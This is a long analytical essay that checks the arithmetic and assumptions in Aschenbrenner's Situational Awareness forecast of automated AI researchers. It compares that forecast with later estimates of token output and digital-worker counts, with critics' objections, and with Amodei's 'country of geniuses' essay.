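Aschenbrenner gives the estimate in a footnote. He expected the largest training clusters of 2027 to contain more than 10 million A100-equivalents and companies' inference fleets to be much larger, so he assumed a fleet in the tens of millions. He estimated each chip's token output from prices. An A100 rented for about $1 an hour, and OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 output tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4. If that price just covered the cost of the hardware, an A100 would have to produce about 33,000 tokens, or $1 worth, every hour.

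| Step | Aschenbrenner's figure | The arithmetic, with 30 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tens of millions of A100-equivalents | 30 million |
| Cost of the chips | $1 an hour each | $30 million an hour |
| Output per dollar | 33,000 tokens | $1 ÷ $0.03 × 1,000 |
| Output of the fleet | About 1 trillion tokens an hour | 990 billion |
| One person's thinking | 6,000 tokens an hour | 100 a minute × 60 |
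| Human-equivalents | About 200 million | 167 million |
| After giving half the chips to experiments | 100 million | 83 million |

Aschenbrenner never chose an exact number of chips, but 30 million produces his trillion tokens an hour, and he then rounded up. With 10 million chips the final estimate would be 28 million copies, and with 90 million it would be 250 million. He said the exact numbers mattered only to show that the idea was plausible. He also noted that a trillion tokens an hour is 24 trillion a day, close to the 30 trillion in Common Crawl without its duplicates.

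A human-equivalent in this calculation is a person who thinks 24 hours a day, every day. Real employees work about eight hours a day, so three of them equal one human-equivalent. Counted in eight-hour days, the whole fleet would do the work of about 500 million people, or 250 million after subtracting the share used for experiments.

Aschenbrenner's rental price of $1 an hour per A100-equivalent was reasonable. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, put the cost of an A100 at $1.50 an hour and of an H100 at $2.10. An H100 is about three times as fast, so it costs $0.70 an hour per A100-equivalent, and $1 lies between $0.70 and $1.50. Aschenbrenner's assumption that OpenAI's price matched its hardware costs was too pessimistic. Erdil estimated that the hardware for a million tokens of GPT-4 output costs about $4.53 when the provider serves many users at once, compared with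 $30 in Aschenbrenner's calculation. On these figures, the same chips could have written more than four times as many tokens as he thought.

A second error has the opposite effect. Aschenbrenner priced only the tokens a model writes, but agents read far more than they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* represents a typical agent request as 25,000 tokens of input for 1,000 of output, and a long one as 128,000 for 1,000. GPT-4 Turbo's input cost $10 per million tokens, so the typical request would have cost 25 cents for reading and 3 cents for writing. At those prices the fleet could support only about a ninth as many researchers. Providers now give large discounts on text a model has recently processed, which removes much of this cost.

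### Token prices since 2024

The calculation applies a 2024 price to a much larger model from 2027. Aschenbrenner justified this with the Chinchilla scaling laws, DeepMind's results on how large a model should be for a given amount of training. Under these laws, the best model size grows with the square root of the training compute. If effective compute rose by 4 orders of magnitude, models would become 100 times larger and each token would cost 100 times as much to produce. But he expected half of these orders of magnitude to come from better algorithms. If the algorithms also made models cheaper to run, they would offset this increase and the price would stay level. He acknowledged that savings in training don't always carry over to inference.

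The prices of leading models have fallen. A 2024 newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, compared OpenAI's prices for a mix of 80% input and 20% output tokens. GPT-4 cost $36 per million tokens in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo later cost $14. GPT-4o cost $7 at first and then $4. GPT-5, released in 2025, cost $10 per million output tokens, a third of the price in Aschenbrenner's calculation.

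The decline has since slowed or stopped. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, reported in 2026 that Google charged $7.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 25% less than for the more capable Carbon and Argon. Carbon and Argon therefore cost $10, and Google planned to double that to $20 on December 1. Other companies' most capable models may cost more. Still, it was fair to assume a level price, although the assumed price was slightly too high for these models.

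This price is easy to confuse with the price of reaching a fixed score on a test, which has fallen much faster. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score and found that the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 per year. Each year, a company can therefore run many more copies of a model with last year's ability, but the number of copies of its newest model grows mainly with its stock of chips.

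Chan and colleagues rely on the faster trend when they write that, after full automation, ordinary efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. If efficiency rose as fast as prices fell, the hundredfold increase would take about two years at the slow end of Epoch AI's range and eight months at the fast end. But some of the price decline comes from cheaper hardware, so efficiency has risen more slowly than prices have fallen.

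### Trading copies for speed

One running copy can count as several human-equivalents. GPT-4 at its release wrote roughly 500 tokens a minute, five times the rate Aschenbrenner assumed for a human, so one copy at that speed would count as five. He expected companies to run fewer copies much faster. For this he used Steinhardt's rule that the chips running k³ copies of a model can instead run one copy k² times faster.

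The rule comes from matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation. A matrix is a two-dimensional grid of numbers, but the arithmetic for multiplying two of them has three dimensions, because every row of one is combined with every column of the other, number by number. Suppose engineers divide the work k ways along each dimension and spread the pieces over k³ groups of chips. Each group does 1/k³ of the arithmetic but must fetch a tile of each matrix that holds 1/k² of its numbers. If fetching and arithmetic originally took equally long, fetching now takes longer, and the job finishes k² times faster instead of k³. The arithmetic units are idle for much of that time, so the total output of the chips falls by a factor of k.

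With k = 5, 125 copies become one copy that runs 25 times faster. If the copies started at 5 times human speed, the new one runs at 125 times human speed, which Aschenbrenner rounded to 100. The original copies together did the work of 625 people and the faster copy does the work of 125, so total output falls by four-fifths.

Aschenbrenner wrote that trading copies for speed would leave 1 million researchers working at about 100 times human speed. This result depends on what the original 100 million copies represented.

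| | If 100 million means human-equivalents | If 100 million means copies at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies before the trade | 20 million | 100 million |
| Human-equivalents before the trade | 100 million | 500 million |
| Copies after dividing by 125 | 160,000 | 800,000 |
| Human-equivalents after, at 125 times human speed | 20 million | 100 million |

His figure of about 1 million matches the right-hand column, but in his footnote on chips and prices he calculates human-equivalents, which belong in the left-hand column. The right-hand column needs five times as much computing power. Correcting this leaves about 160,000 fast researchers, each able to do a year's thinking in three days.

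He also predicted 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed "not long after" the automation of AI research. That is 10 billion human-equivalents, 100 times his original estimate. The automated researchers would have to achieve this increase themselves by making models faster. As a precedent, he cited Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google released about a year after GPT-4. He judged it about ten times faster than GPT-4, with similar reasoning ability.

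This trade has a limit. The groups of chips have to combine partial results several times for each layer of the model, and Erdil showed that this takes longer as the number of groups grows, until adding chips slows the model down. On H100s, he estimated a maximum of 106 tokens a second for GPT-4 and 215 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights. Aschenbrenner's 100 times human speed is 167 tokens a second, which is above the limit for GPT-4 but below the limit for DeepSeek-V3. At the limit, a single user's request occupies the whole group of chips. For GPT-4 that means 460 H100s, which at $2 an hour each would cost about $2,400 per million tokens.

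Moderate speeds are far cheaper. In Erdil's model, GPT-4 can write 61 tokens a second at $4.53 per million tokens, which is 37 times Aschenbrenner's human rate. Each generation of Nvidia hardware that Erdil compared raised the speed available at a given cost by only about 25%. Steinhardt's version of the claim, 125 times human speed, is harder to meet because he assumed that people think at 500 tokens a minute. It would require more than 1,000 tokens a second.

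### Later counts of AI workers

In 2023, Steinhardt had estimated that the company that trained a leading model in 2030 would have enough chips to run about 1.5 million copies of it at human speed. At the slower human speed Aschenbrenner assumed, that is 7.5 million human-equivalents. Steinhardt added that a company with strong reasons could perhaps run ten times as many, which would bring his forecast close to Aschenbrenner's, though for a date three years later.

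Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, had real usage to work from. They estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways:

- OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. Allowing for the time chips spend waiting, these could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
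- ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again for business customers who connect their own software, the total was about 20 trillion.

Their combined median was 19 trillion tokens a day, about 80% of what Aschenbrenner had expected from the whole fleet in 2027. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a December 2025 interview remark that also put an AI company's output at around 10 trillion tokens a day or more. Google reported about 35 trillion a day in mid-2025, but that figure covers all the tokens its models processed, which would include input text.

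OpenAI reached this output with much less hardware than Aschenbrenner had assumed. Its inference chips were equivalent to about 1.4 million A100s, a twentieth of the 30 million in his calculation, so each A100-equivalent produced about 16 times as many tokens as he had allowed. A fleet of the size he assumed was still a long way off. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Each is worth about two and a half H100s, so the world had the equivalent of some 60 million A100s, and one company would have needed half of that to reach 30 million.

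By Aschenbrenner's conversion of 100 tokens to a minute of human thought, 19 trillion tokens a day is about 130 million people thinking around the clock. OpenAI didn't have the equivalent of 130 million researchers in 2025, because GPT-5 couldn't do the whole job, and even on the tasks it could do, it needed far more than 100 tokens to replace a minute of a person's work.

Denain and colleagues tried two conversions of their own. In the first, they took a person's thinking speed as 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and got 80 million workers. In the second, they used software tasks from METR. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day, which gave 2.4 to 24 million workers. They combined the two into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about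 300 million. The article's summary line gives "tens of millions", which is higher than its median.

Chan and colleagues followed the same method in September 2026, using 10 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI. For a researcher's working day they used 500,000 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. This gives 20 million researchers, or 2 to 200 million allowing a factor of ten either way. Models might need more or fewer tokens than that to match a day of a researcher's work. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as the models of 2026.

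The 2026 blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, from 01.me, estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million AI workers. It assumes each worker produces 57.6 million output tokens a month, which is 100 tokens a second for 160 hours.

| Count | Covers | Tokens a day | Tokens per eight-hour day of work | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, for 2027 | Whole fleet, before experiments | 24 trillion | 48,000 | 500 million |
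| Epoch AI, 2025, from thinking speed | OpenAI | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025, from METR's tasks | OpenAI | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | OpenAI | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| 01.me, 2026 | World | About 20 trillion (implied) | 2.9 million | 6.8 million |

The daily totals differ by a factor of about 2.4, while the tokens per working day differ by a factor of more than 160. Nearly all the disagreement about the number of workers therefore comes from different assumptions about how many tokens a model needs to do a day's work. The world total implied by 01.me is about the same as Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone, so at least one of them is far off.

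Part of the difficulty is that human thought has no natural length in tokens. Steinhardt cited research that people think in flashes of a few words, at about 380 words a minute. Writing each flash out as a full sentence would raise the rate to about 4,200 words a minute, or 2.7 million tokens in a working day, which is within the range from METR's tasks. A language model that reasons in text has to write its thoughts out. The ratio of tokens to human thinking time also depends on the task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thinking time would suggest, and many more for debugging. According to the forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, the number of tokens per unit of useful work is poorly measured, and the estimates depend on this number more than on any other.

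Aschenbrenner knew future models would use more tokens to think, but he believed his rate of 100 tokens a minute already covered this. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 17 to 170 times that number. An hour of work cost $1 to $10, compared with 18 cents in his calculation, even though the price per token had fallen by two-thirds. That is still well below the $50 to $100 that Denain and colleagues give as a software engineer's hourly pay.

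Estimating the workforce from the brain's computing power, as Davidson and Karnofsky had done, gives a much lower figure. Denain and colleagues assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which meant OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 workers. All of these counts are also based on using the company's entire inference fleet for digital workers, with none left to serve paying customers. But the leading AI companies together employed only about 10,000 people in 2025, and not all of them did research. Even Epoch AI's low figure of 400,000 would be 40 times that number.

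## The 2024 argument for tenfold faster progress and its critics

A leading AI company in 2024 had a few hundred people improving its algorithms. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimated that 100 million automated researchers, some working faster than people, would multiply that effort about a million times. He expected this to make progress only ten times faster, and he thought even that was probably conservative.

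The argument starts from the trend in algorithmic efficiency, which improves by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. At ten times that rate, a decade of progress, or 5 OOMs, would take one year and require no new chips. Five OOMs is about the increase in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner concluded that superintelligence could arrive within a year of the automated researcher.

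If a millionfold increase in research effort speeds progress up only tenfold, the returns to extra researchers are very low. Ten is the sixth root of a million, so if the pace of progress were proportional to a fixed power of research effort, that power would be one-sixth, and doubling the workforce would speed progress up by 12%. This makes the disputed number of copies less important. Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million digital workers is about 23,000 times a staff of 300, which would still make progress more than five times faster.

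Rogero (2024), in *Situational Awareness Summarized*, asked why progress in a year should equal a decade's worth instead of a century's or a millennium's. Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure is his judgement of how much more a company could get out of the same chips, and he doesn't derive it.

Other researchers made similar guesses. In March 2024, three months before the essay appeared, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each employee. This would multiply research labour by 900 while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that they expected progress to be perhaps 2 to 20 times faster, with great uncertainty. The essay's tenfold estimate falls within that range, though the essay assumes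 a far larger, millionfold increase in research labour. But there were only five interviewees, all from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who already expect fast progress.

### A million times more researchers on the same chips

Aschenbrenner considered experiment compute the most important bottleneck. The AI copies would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers have, and many copies might have to wait for results. But he argued that they could use those chips at least ten times more effectively.

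Aschenbrenner argued that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, since they usually test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took eight chips and a few days to train. He forecast that a company in 2027 could train 100,000 models of GPT-4's level in a year on its main cluster. He also expected automated researchers to run fewer of the large-scale tests that confirm minor gains and to pursue only big gains.

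By 2027 the leading models would have grown too. A GPT-4-level model would be about 5 orders of magnitude behind the best one, roughly as far as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. One of Forethought's interviewees noted that training on human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Someone who had tried it only on GPT-2 might have dropped one of the most useful ideas in the field. Small experiments are therefore a good guide only to ideas that work at every size. Aschenbrenner hoped the copies would spend a lot of early effort learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments. That would help a great deal, but the copies would first have to discover how to do it.

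He also expected fewer wasted runs, because a thousand copies could each spend the equivalent of a month checking an experiment's code before it started. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding silly bugs, getting things right the first time and running only informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Forethought's interviewees were less sure. One saw a significant gain from avoiding subtle mistakes, such as running an experiment that answers a misguided question. But large experiments lose little time to coding errors, because teams have usually found them at small scale. Small experiments mainly take up coding time, so abundant labour would save the most on experiments that use little compute.

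The remaining reason is better intuition about which experiments to try. An intern at a leading company told Aschenbrenner that for months they had proposed experiments to a senior researcher, who kept saying the results were predictable and the experiments unnecessary. Automated researchers trained to predict the results of millions of past experiments might become far better at this than any person, and might learn to stop a run that will fail after its first 1%. Aschenbrenner quotes the researcher Jason Wei, who said that people who can set the dozens of details of a large run by instinct and get it right the first time are "10-100x AI researchers".

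The interviewees disagreed most about how much better than people an AI could be at choosing experiments. One thought that many people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get. Another thought a few experiments are worth vastly more than the rest, so an AI that picked more of them would gain a lot. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes the pessimistic view to its conclusion, that as long as compute is the bottleneck, a company should run no digital researchers until their ideas are better than the best human's. That goes too far for small experiments, where faster coding helps regardless of who had the idea. It is about right for the largest experiments, where the tenfold claim depends much more on the quality of the AI copies than on their number.

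Aschenbrenner added that the copies' discoveries would make training more efficient, and each tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same cluster run ten times as many experiments on models of a given ability. He also suggested that the copies might find a way to train on the inference fleet, which would give them at least ten times more compute. But those chips also run the copies, so his estimate partly counts them twice. A company might still want to move chips from running copies to training, because if research speed grows with the sixth root of the number of copies, giving up half of them would slow research by only about a tenth.

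Even with perfect experiments, a company would still have to train the new model, which takes months. Aschenbrenner expected this to happen only once or a few times during the year, with each run combining several orders of magnitude of improvements. He found this "kind of scary", since abilities might then jump instead of rising gradually. Alternatively, the company could use one of its five orders of magnitude of improvement to finish a run in days.

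These reasons are arguments, not measurements. Economists later tried to measure how well research labour substitutes for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

### James Bradbury's objection

The counterargument Aschenbrenner found most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics do machine-learning research, while perhaps a thousand people inside the AI companies produce most of the algorithmic progress in leading models. If adding researchers sped up progress so much, the academics should be contributing more. Bradbury's explanation is that they don't have enough compute.

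Aschenbrenner first replied that the numbers are misleading. Counting only strong researchers, he put the academics in the thousands, probably not many more than the companies employ. This is a fair reply, and his own low estimate of the returns to adding researchers strengthens it. If progress scales with the sixth root of the number of researchers, even 20 times as many would speed it up by only about 65%, which would be hard to detect in the history of the field.

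He also said that academics worked on the wrong things, since until recently the vast majority weren't studying language models. This partly concedes Bradbury's point, because a lack of chips is a good reason for a university group to study something else. He argued more convincingly that academics lack access to the large body of unpublished detail that companies keep about how they train their models. Without it, academics often can't tell which problems matter. They may also compare a new method with a badly tuned version of the old one, so nobody can tell whether the new method is an improvement. Automated researchers inside a company would have all of this knowledge.

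Aschenbrenner's last answer was that academics have none of the automated researchers' advantages in speed and reading. That is true, but Bradbury's question is whether those advantages make up for missing compute, and listing them doesn't answer it. Aschenbrenner's counterexample is also weak. Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI without making much faster algorithmic progress. If the rumour was right, it shows that compute isn't sufficient, but Bradbury had only said it was necessary.

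Academics differ from company researchers in their chips, topics and knowledge, so their record can't show which difference matters, or what would happen if a company kept its cluster and gained a huge number of researchers. The nearest evidence is testimony, such as that of a Forethought interviewee who said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not bring enormous speed-ups. Aschenbrenner concluded that it was reasonable to be unsure whether automated researchers could get around the compute bottleneck, but unreasonable to be confident that they couldn't.

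### The last tasks and the slower schedule

Davidson had argued that the tasks AI can't yet do limit the gain from automating the rest. Aschenbrenner accepted this for the economy as a whole, but replied that he was talking about one small occupation, and that AI could fully automate research while people still went to human hairdressers.

He did expect the last 10% of a researcher's job to be especially hard to automate. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), published that August, suggests which parts that might include. It found that coding and debugging take up most of a project, while planning and forming hypotheses take much less time but are just as important. The eight researchers interviewed said AI had difficulty with reliability, open-ended planning, deep reasoning, making real use of long documents, and novelty. One explained why reliability matters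 so much: if an agent tries out a method from a paper and reports failure, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

The eight disagreed about speed. Two expected agents to carry out experiments from plain descriptions within five years, which might automate half or more of their work. At the other end, one called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. These were opinions about the models of mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1.

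Aschenbrenner's best guess was that the hard tasks would delay a tenfold speed-up by only a couple of years. His slower schedule has three stages. The last column multiplies his speed-ups by the human pace of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year.

| Period | What the AI can do | Speed of progress | Algorithmic gain at that yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most of an engineer's job, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times | 0.75 to 1 OOM |
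| 2027/28 | More than 90% of a researcher's job | 3 times or more | 1.5 OOMs |
| 2028/29 | The whole job | 10 times or more | 5 OOMs |

The middle stage fits Aschenbrenner's other numbers well. By Davidson's upper guess, automating 90% of the tasks would multiply output 1,000 times, and the sixth root of 1,000 is 3.2. The dates have less support. Rogero saw no real argument for a delay of only a few years and called it more of a gut-level guess. Aschenbrenner argued that some unhobbling or one more generation of models would probably close the remaining gaps, extrapolating from how quickly earlier gaps had closed. The first stage covers late 2026, so AI companies' measurements of their own speed-ups can begin to test it.

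### How far algorithms can improve

Algorithms can't keep improving forever. Training GPT-4 took at most 4×10²⁵ FLOP, so an efficiency gain of 25 orders of magnitude would mean training an equally good model with at most four additions or multiplications. Aschenbrenner called that clearly impossible but saw no such problem with a gain of 5 orders of magnitude.

Even 5 OOMs would be a lot on top of the 2 OOMs of algorithmic gains he already expected between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. With 7 OOMs in total, training a GPT-4-level model would take between 8×10¹⁷ and 4×10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 at peak speed could do in 13 to 67 minutes. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token, a model with a billion weights could train on at most about 700 million tokens with that much compute, while Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion. It is hard to see how a model could pick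 up GPT-4's breadth of factual knowledge from so little text, however well it learned.

The lower limit on GPT-4's cost is a problem for copying GPT-4 cheaply, but a smaller one for the rest of the argument. Better algorithms can also make a large training run produce a more capable model, and Aschenbrenner noted that the limit doesn't rule out such gains. The automated researchers would mostly be looking for these gains.

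He gave several reasons to think there was plenty of room for improvement. Llama 3 spent as much computation on predicting the word "and" as on the answer to a complicated question. Models that reason by writing out their thoughts probably do so inefficiently. People also learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need. This last comparison is too favorable to his argument, since evolution shaped the brain before it received any data, but the waste he described in current models was real.

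### When ideas get harder to find

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further order of magnitude takes more work than the last. Aschenbrenner, who had studied this as an economist, accepted it. It leads to the objections that the 100 million copies might only just keep progress at its old pace, or might speed it up briefly and then run out of good ideas.

He answered both with a rough calculation. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms improve 100-fold in four years. Over the same length of time, a leading company's research staff had grown perhaps tenfold, from tens of people to hundreds. If that growth was enough to sustain the trend, then thousands of researchers would be enough for the next four years, and a company with 100 million automated researchers would have far more than it needed. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if the increase in effort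 exactly matched the increase in difficulty.

By the same numbers, progress could speed itself up. A 100-fold improvement in efficiency would let the same chips run 100 times as many copies, while the next 100-fold improvement would need only ten times as much effort, so it would arrive in about a tenth of the time. Davidson had estimated the returns to research effort, or *r*, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates in this way only if *r* is above 1, and in Aschenbrenner's calculation it is about 2.

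An *r* of 2 is probably too high. *Situational Awareness* itself, in its first chapter, puts the algorithmic gains between GPT-2 and GPT-4, also about four years, at 1 to 2 OOMs. If the true figure was 1 OOM, a tenfold improvement took a tenfold increase in staff, and *r* is 1. The companies' computing power also grew enormously over those years, and the extra experiments this allowed contributed to the new algorithms. The copies would not have that growth during an intelligence explosion. A company's staff also use ideas from outside, so counting only its own researchers leaves out part of the effort. Davidson's earlier estimate of *r* was 1.25, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gave more formal estimates in 2025.

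Aschenbrenner also argued that a large one-time gain was possible even if *r* was below 1. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which permanently changes the rate of progress. He gave the example of a country that raises its science spending from 1% to 20% of GDP. Growth would eventually return to its old rate, but the extra discoveries could speed up the economy for decades first.

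A level effect could be large even with poor returns. Suppose *r* is 0.5, so that a tenfold improvement needs a hundredfold increase in cumulative effort. Suppose also that people at the company have put in 1,000 researcher-years so far, and that 100 million copies then start work, with their number growing as the software becomes more efficient. If compute for experiments were unlimited, algorithms would improve by about 4.7 OOMs in the first year but only 0.3 OOMs in the second, which is slower than people managed before automation. Nearly all of Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs would arrive on time, but the explosion would end after the first year.

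The assumption about compute matters more than the value of *r*. With *r* at 2, the same calculation makes progress infinite after about five minutes, but the speed of experiments would have limited progress long before then. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that once researchers have fully optimized their experiments, progress on a fixed stock of chips will slow down. The gains from fewer bugs and better choices are therefore also a level effect. The essay's calculation can answer the objection about ideas, but it doesn't resolve the compute bottleneck.

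### What the 2024 critics said

Rogero thought 100 million researchers might run into Brooks's Law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later because they have to coordinate. Copies of one model may also duplicate each other's work. Aschenbrenner had partly addressed this, since he expected the copies to share what they knew much more easily than people do, and his slower schedule allowed time for the problems of running such a large organization. He also assumed low returns to extra researchers, so even if nine copies in ten added nothing, the sixth root would still give a speed-up of almost seven.

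In *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) wrote that he did not expect an intelligence explosion in the 2020s and that there might never be one. Many leading AI researchers, however, expect AI to have a greater impact than any earlier technological revolution because they think it will automate its own development, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in 2025.

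The most detailed of these critiques appeared in August 2024 in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Kannegieter argued that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on several leaps of faith about reasoning, data and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Almost all of his objections concern whether the automated researcher would arrive on time, and he hardly discusses how it would affect the pace of research.

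On data, Kannegieter cited an estimate that high-quality public text could run out around 2028, and warned that copyright lawsuits could deprive companies of text they already used. Text written by AI was also filling the internet with errors that later models would learn. Aschenbrenner had already raised the shortage and said there was a "very real chance things stall out", but he pointed to AlphaGo's practice games as the way around it. Kannegieter called this faith, and noted that every game of Go has a clear winner while most real tasks have no such score. That is a good objection to using AlphaGo as a model for office work, but a weaker one for AI research, where many results are easy to measure. By mid-2026, the shortage hadn't stopped effective compute from growing on Aschenbrenner's trend.

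Another of Kannegieter's points about data went unanswered. Much expert knowledge isn't written down, and some experts can't explain how they do what they do. The senior researcher who could predict the intern's results is an example. Aschenbrenner's proposal to train models on the outcomes of millions of experiments might teach them some of this knowledge, but only where the companies had kept good records, including records of failures.

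Kannegieter went further and wrote that large language models can't reason. He pointed to GPT-4's failures at multiplying five-digit numbers and to the ARC abstract puzzles, on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Aschenbrenner had blamed most such failures on hobbling, and later events favour him here. OpenAI released o1 a month after Kannegieter's article, and the reasoning models that followed made Kannegieter's general claim untenable.

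Kannegieter's strongest point was about hallucinations, a word he found only once in the essay's 165 pages. An automated researcher that invents even a small share of its results, and then builds on them, would soon produce useless work. Aschenbrenner's nearest answers were that models would learn to correct their own mistakes and that copies would check one another's code. One safeguard is that anyone can repeat a suspicious experiment, but this uses compute, so unreliable copies would use up more of the one input that a million times more researchers can't supply.

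Kannegieter also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060, though he noted doubts about who had chosen to respond. His main worry was that leaders who believed a race for superintelligence would end within a few years might nationalize AI companies or shut out foreign researchers. He argued that even a decade's delay would leave time for safety research and diplomacy. It would postpone the tenfold speed-up without making it less likely.

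## Company essays and safety rules in late 2024

Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* as a former employee of an AI company. By October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly described a very similar system. That month, Anthropic added a version of the automated researcher to its safety rules.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asked what the world might gain from AI if everything went well. He disliked the term AGI, which he found imprecise, and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He gave it six properties:

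- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It has every interface available to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it uses them more skilfully than the most capable people.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary.
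- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The resources that trained it can run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with extra training for some groups.

Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Remote access and weeks of independent work also define the drop-in remote worker, but Amodei set a much higher standard of skill than Aschenbrenner, whose worker only had to be as good as the employee it replaced.

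Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. He assumed it would come reasonably soon, without arguing for the date, and wrote about the five to ten years afterwards, so his essay adds little evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further, which moved his earliest date to about 2027.

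Amodei's workforce is about the same size as Aschenbrenner's. One million instances at 10 times human speed would equal 10 million people, and five million at 100 times would equal 500 million. Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents falls within that range, as do the 50 million geniuses that Amodei asked readers in 2026 to imagine. Amodei based the speed on existing models, which could write a page in perhaps 20 seconds. If a page holds 500 words, that is about 2,000 tokens a minute, or 20 times the speed Aschenbrenner assumed for human thought. Amodei gave no number of chips. He also assigned the whole training cluster to running instances, while Aschenbrenner kept half of his chips for experiments.

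### Limits on what intelligence can add

Amodei rejected both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrowed the economic concept of marginal return, which is the gain from one more unit of an input while the others stay fixed. He argued that more intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. He listed five possible limits of this kind.

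Amodei described five limits on what greater intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another. Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even an enormous increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly. Laws, habits and institutions also slow things down, as with clinical trials. The last limit is the laws of physics, which nobody can break. Amodei expected intelligence to find ways past most of these obstacles eventually, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, so he thought they would matter most at the start.

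Despite these limits, he expected very fast progress in biology. He estimated that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thought that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. One reason was that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. Another was that many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Such delays give his view some support, but late discoveries look easier in hindsight than they were.

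Amodei discussed AI research itself only in a footnote, where he wrote that powerful AI would probably help to create more powerful AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence would make the effect smaller than readers might imagine. He disagreed with Aschenbrenner less than this suggests. Aschenbrenner also assumed steeply diminishing returns to extra researchers, and Amodei accepted that AI would keep getting smarter quickly. The five limiting factors Amodei listed mostly concern what smarter AI could then achieve in other fields. They don't include a shortage of computing power for experiments, which Aschenbrenner considered the main obstacle. The essay therefore does little to settle whether automated research would speed itself up.

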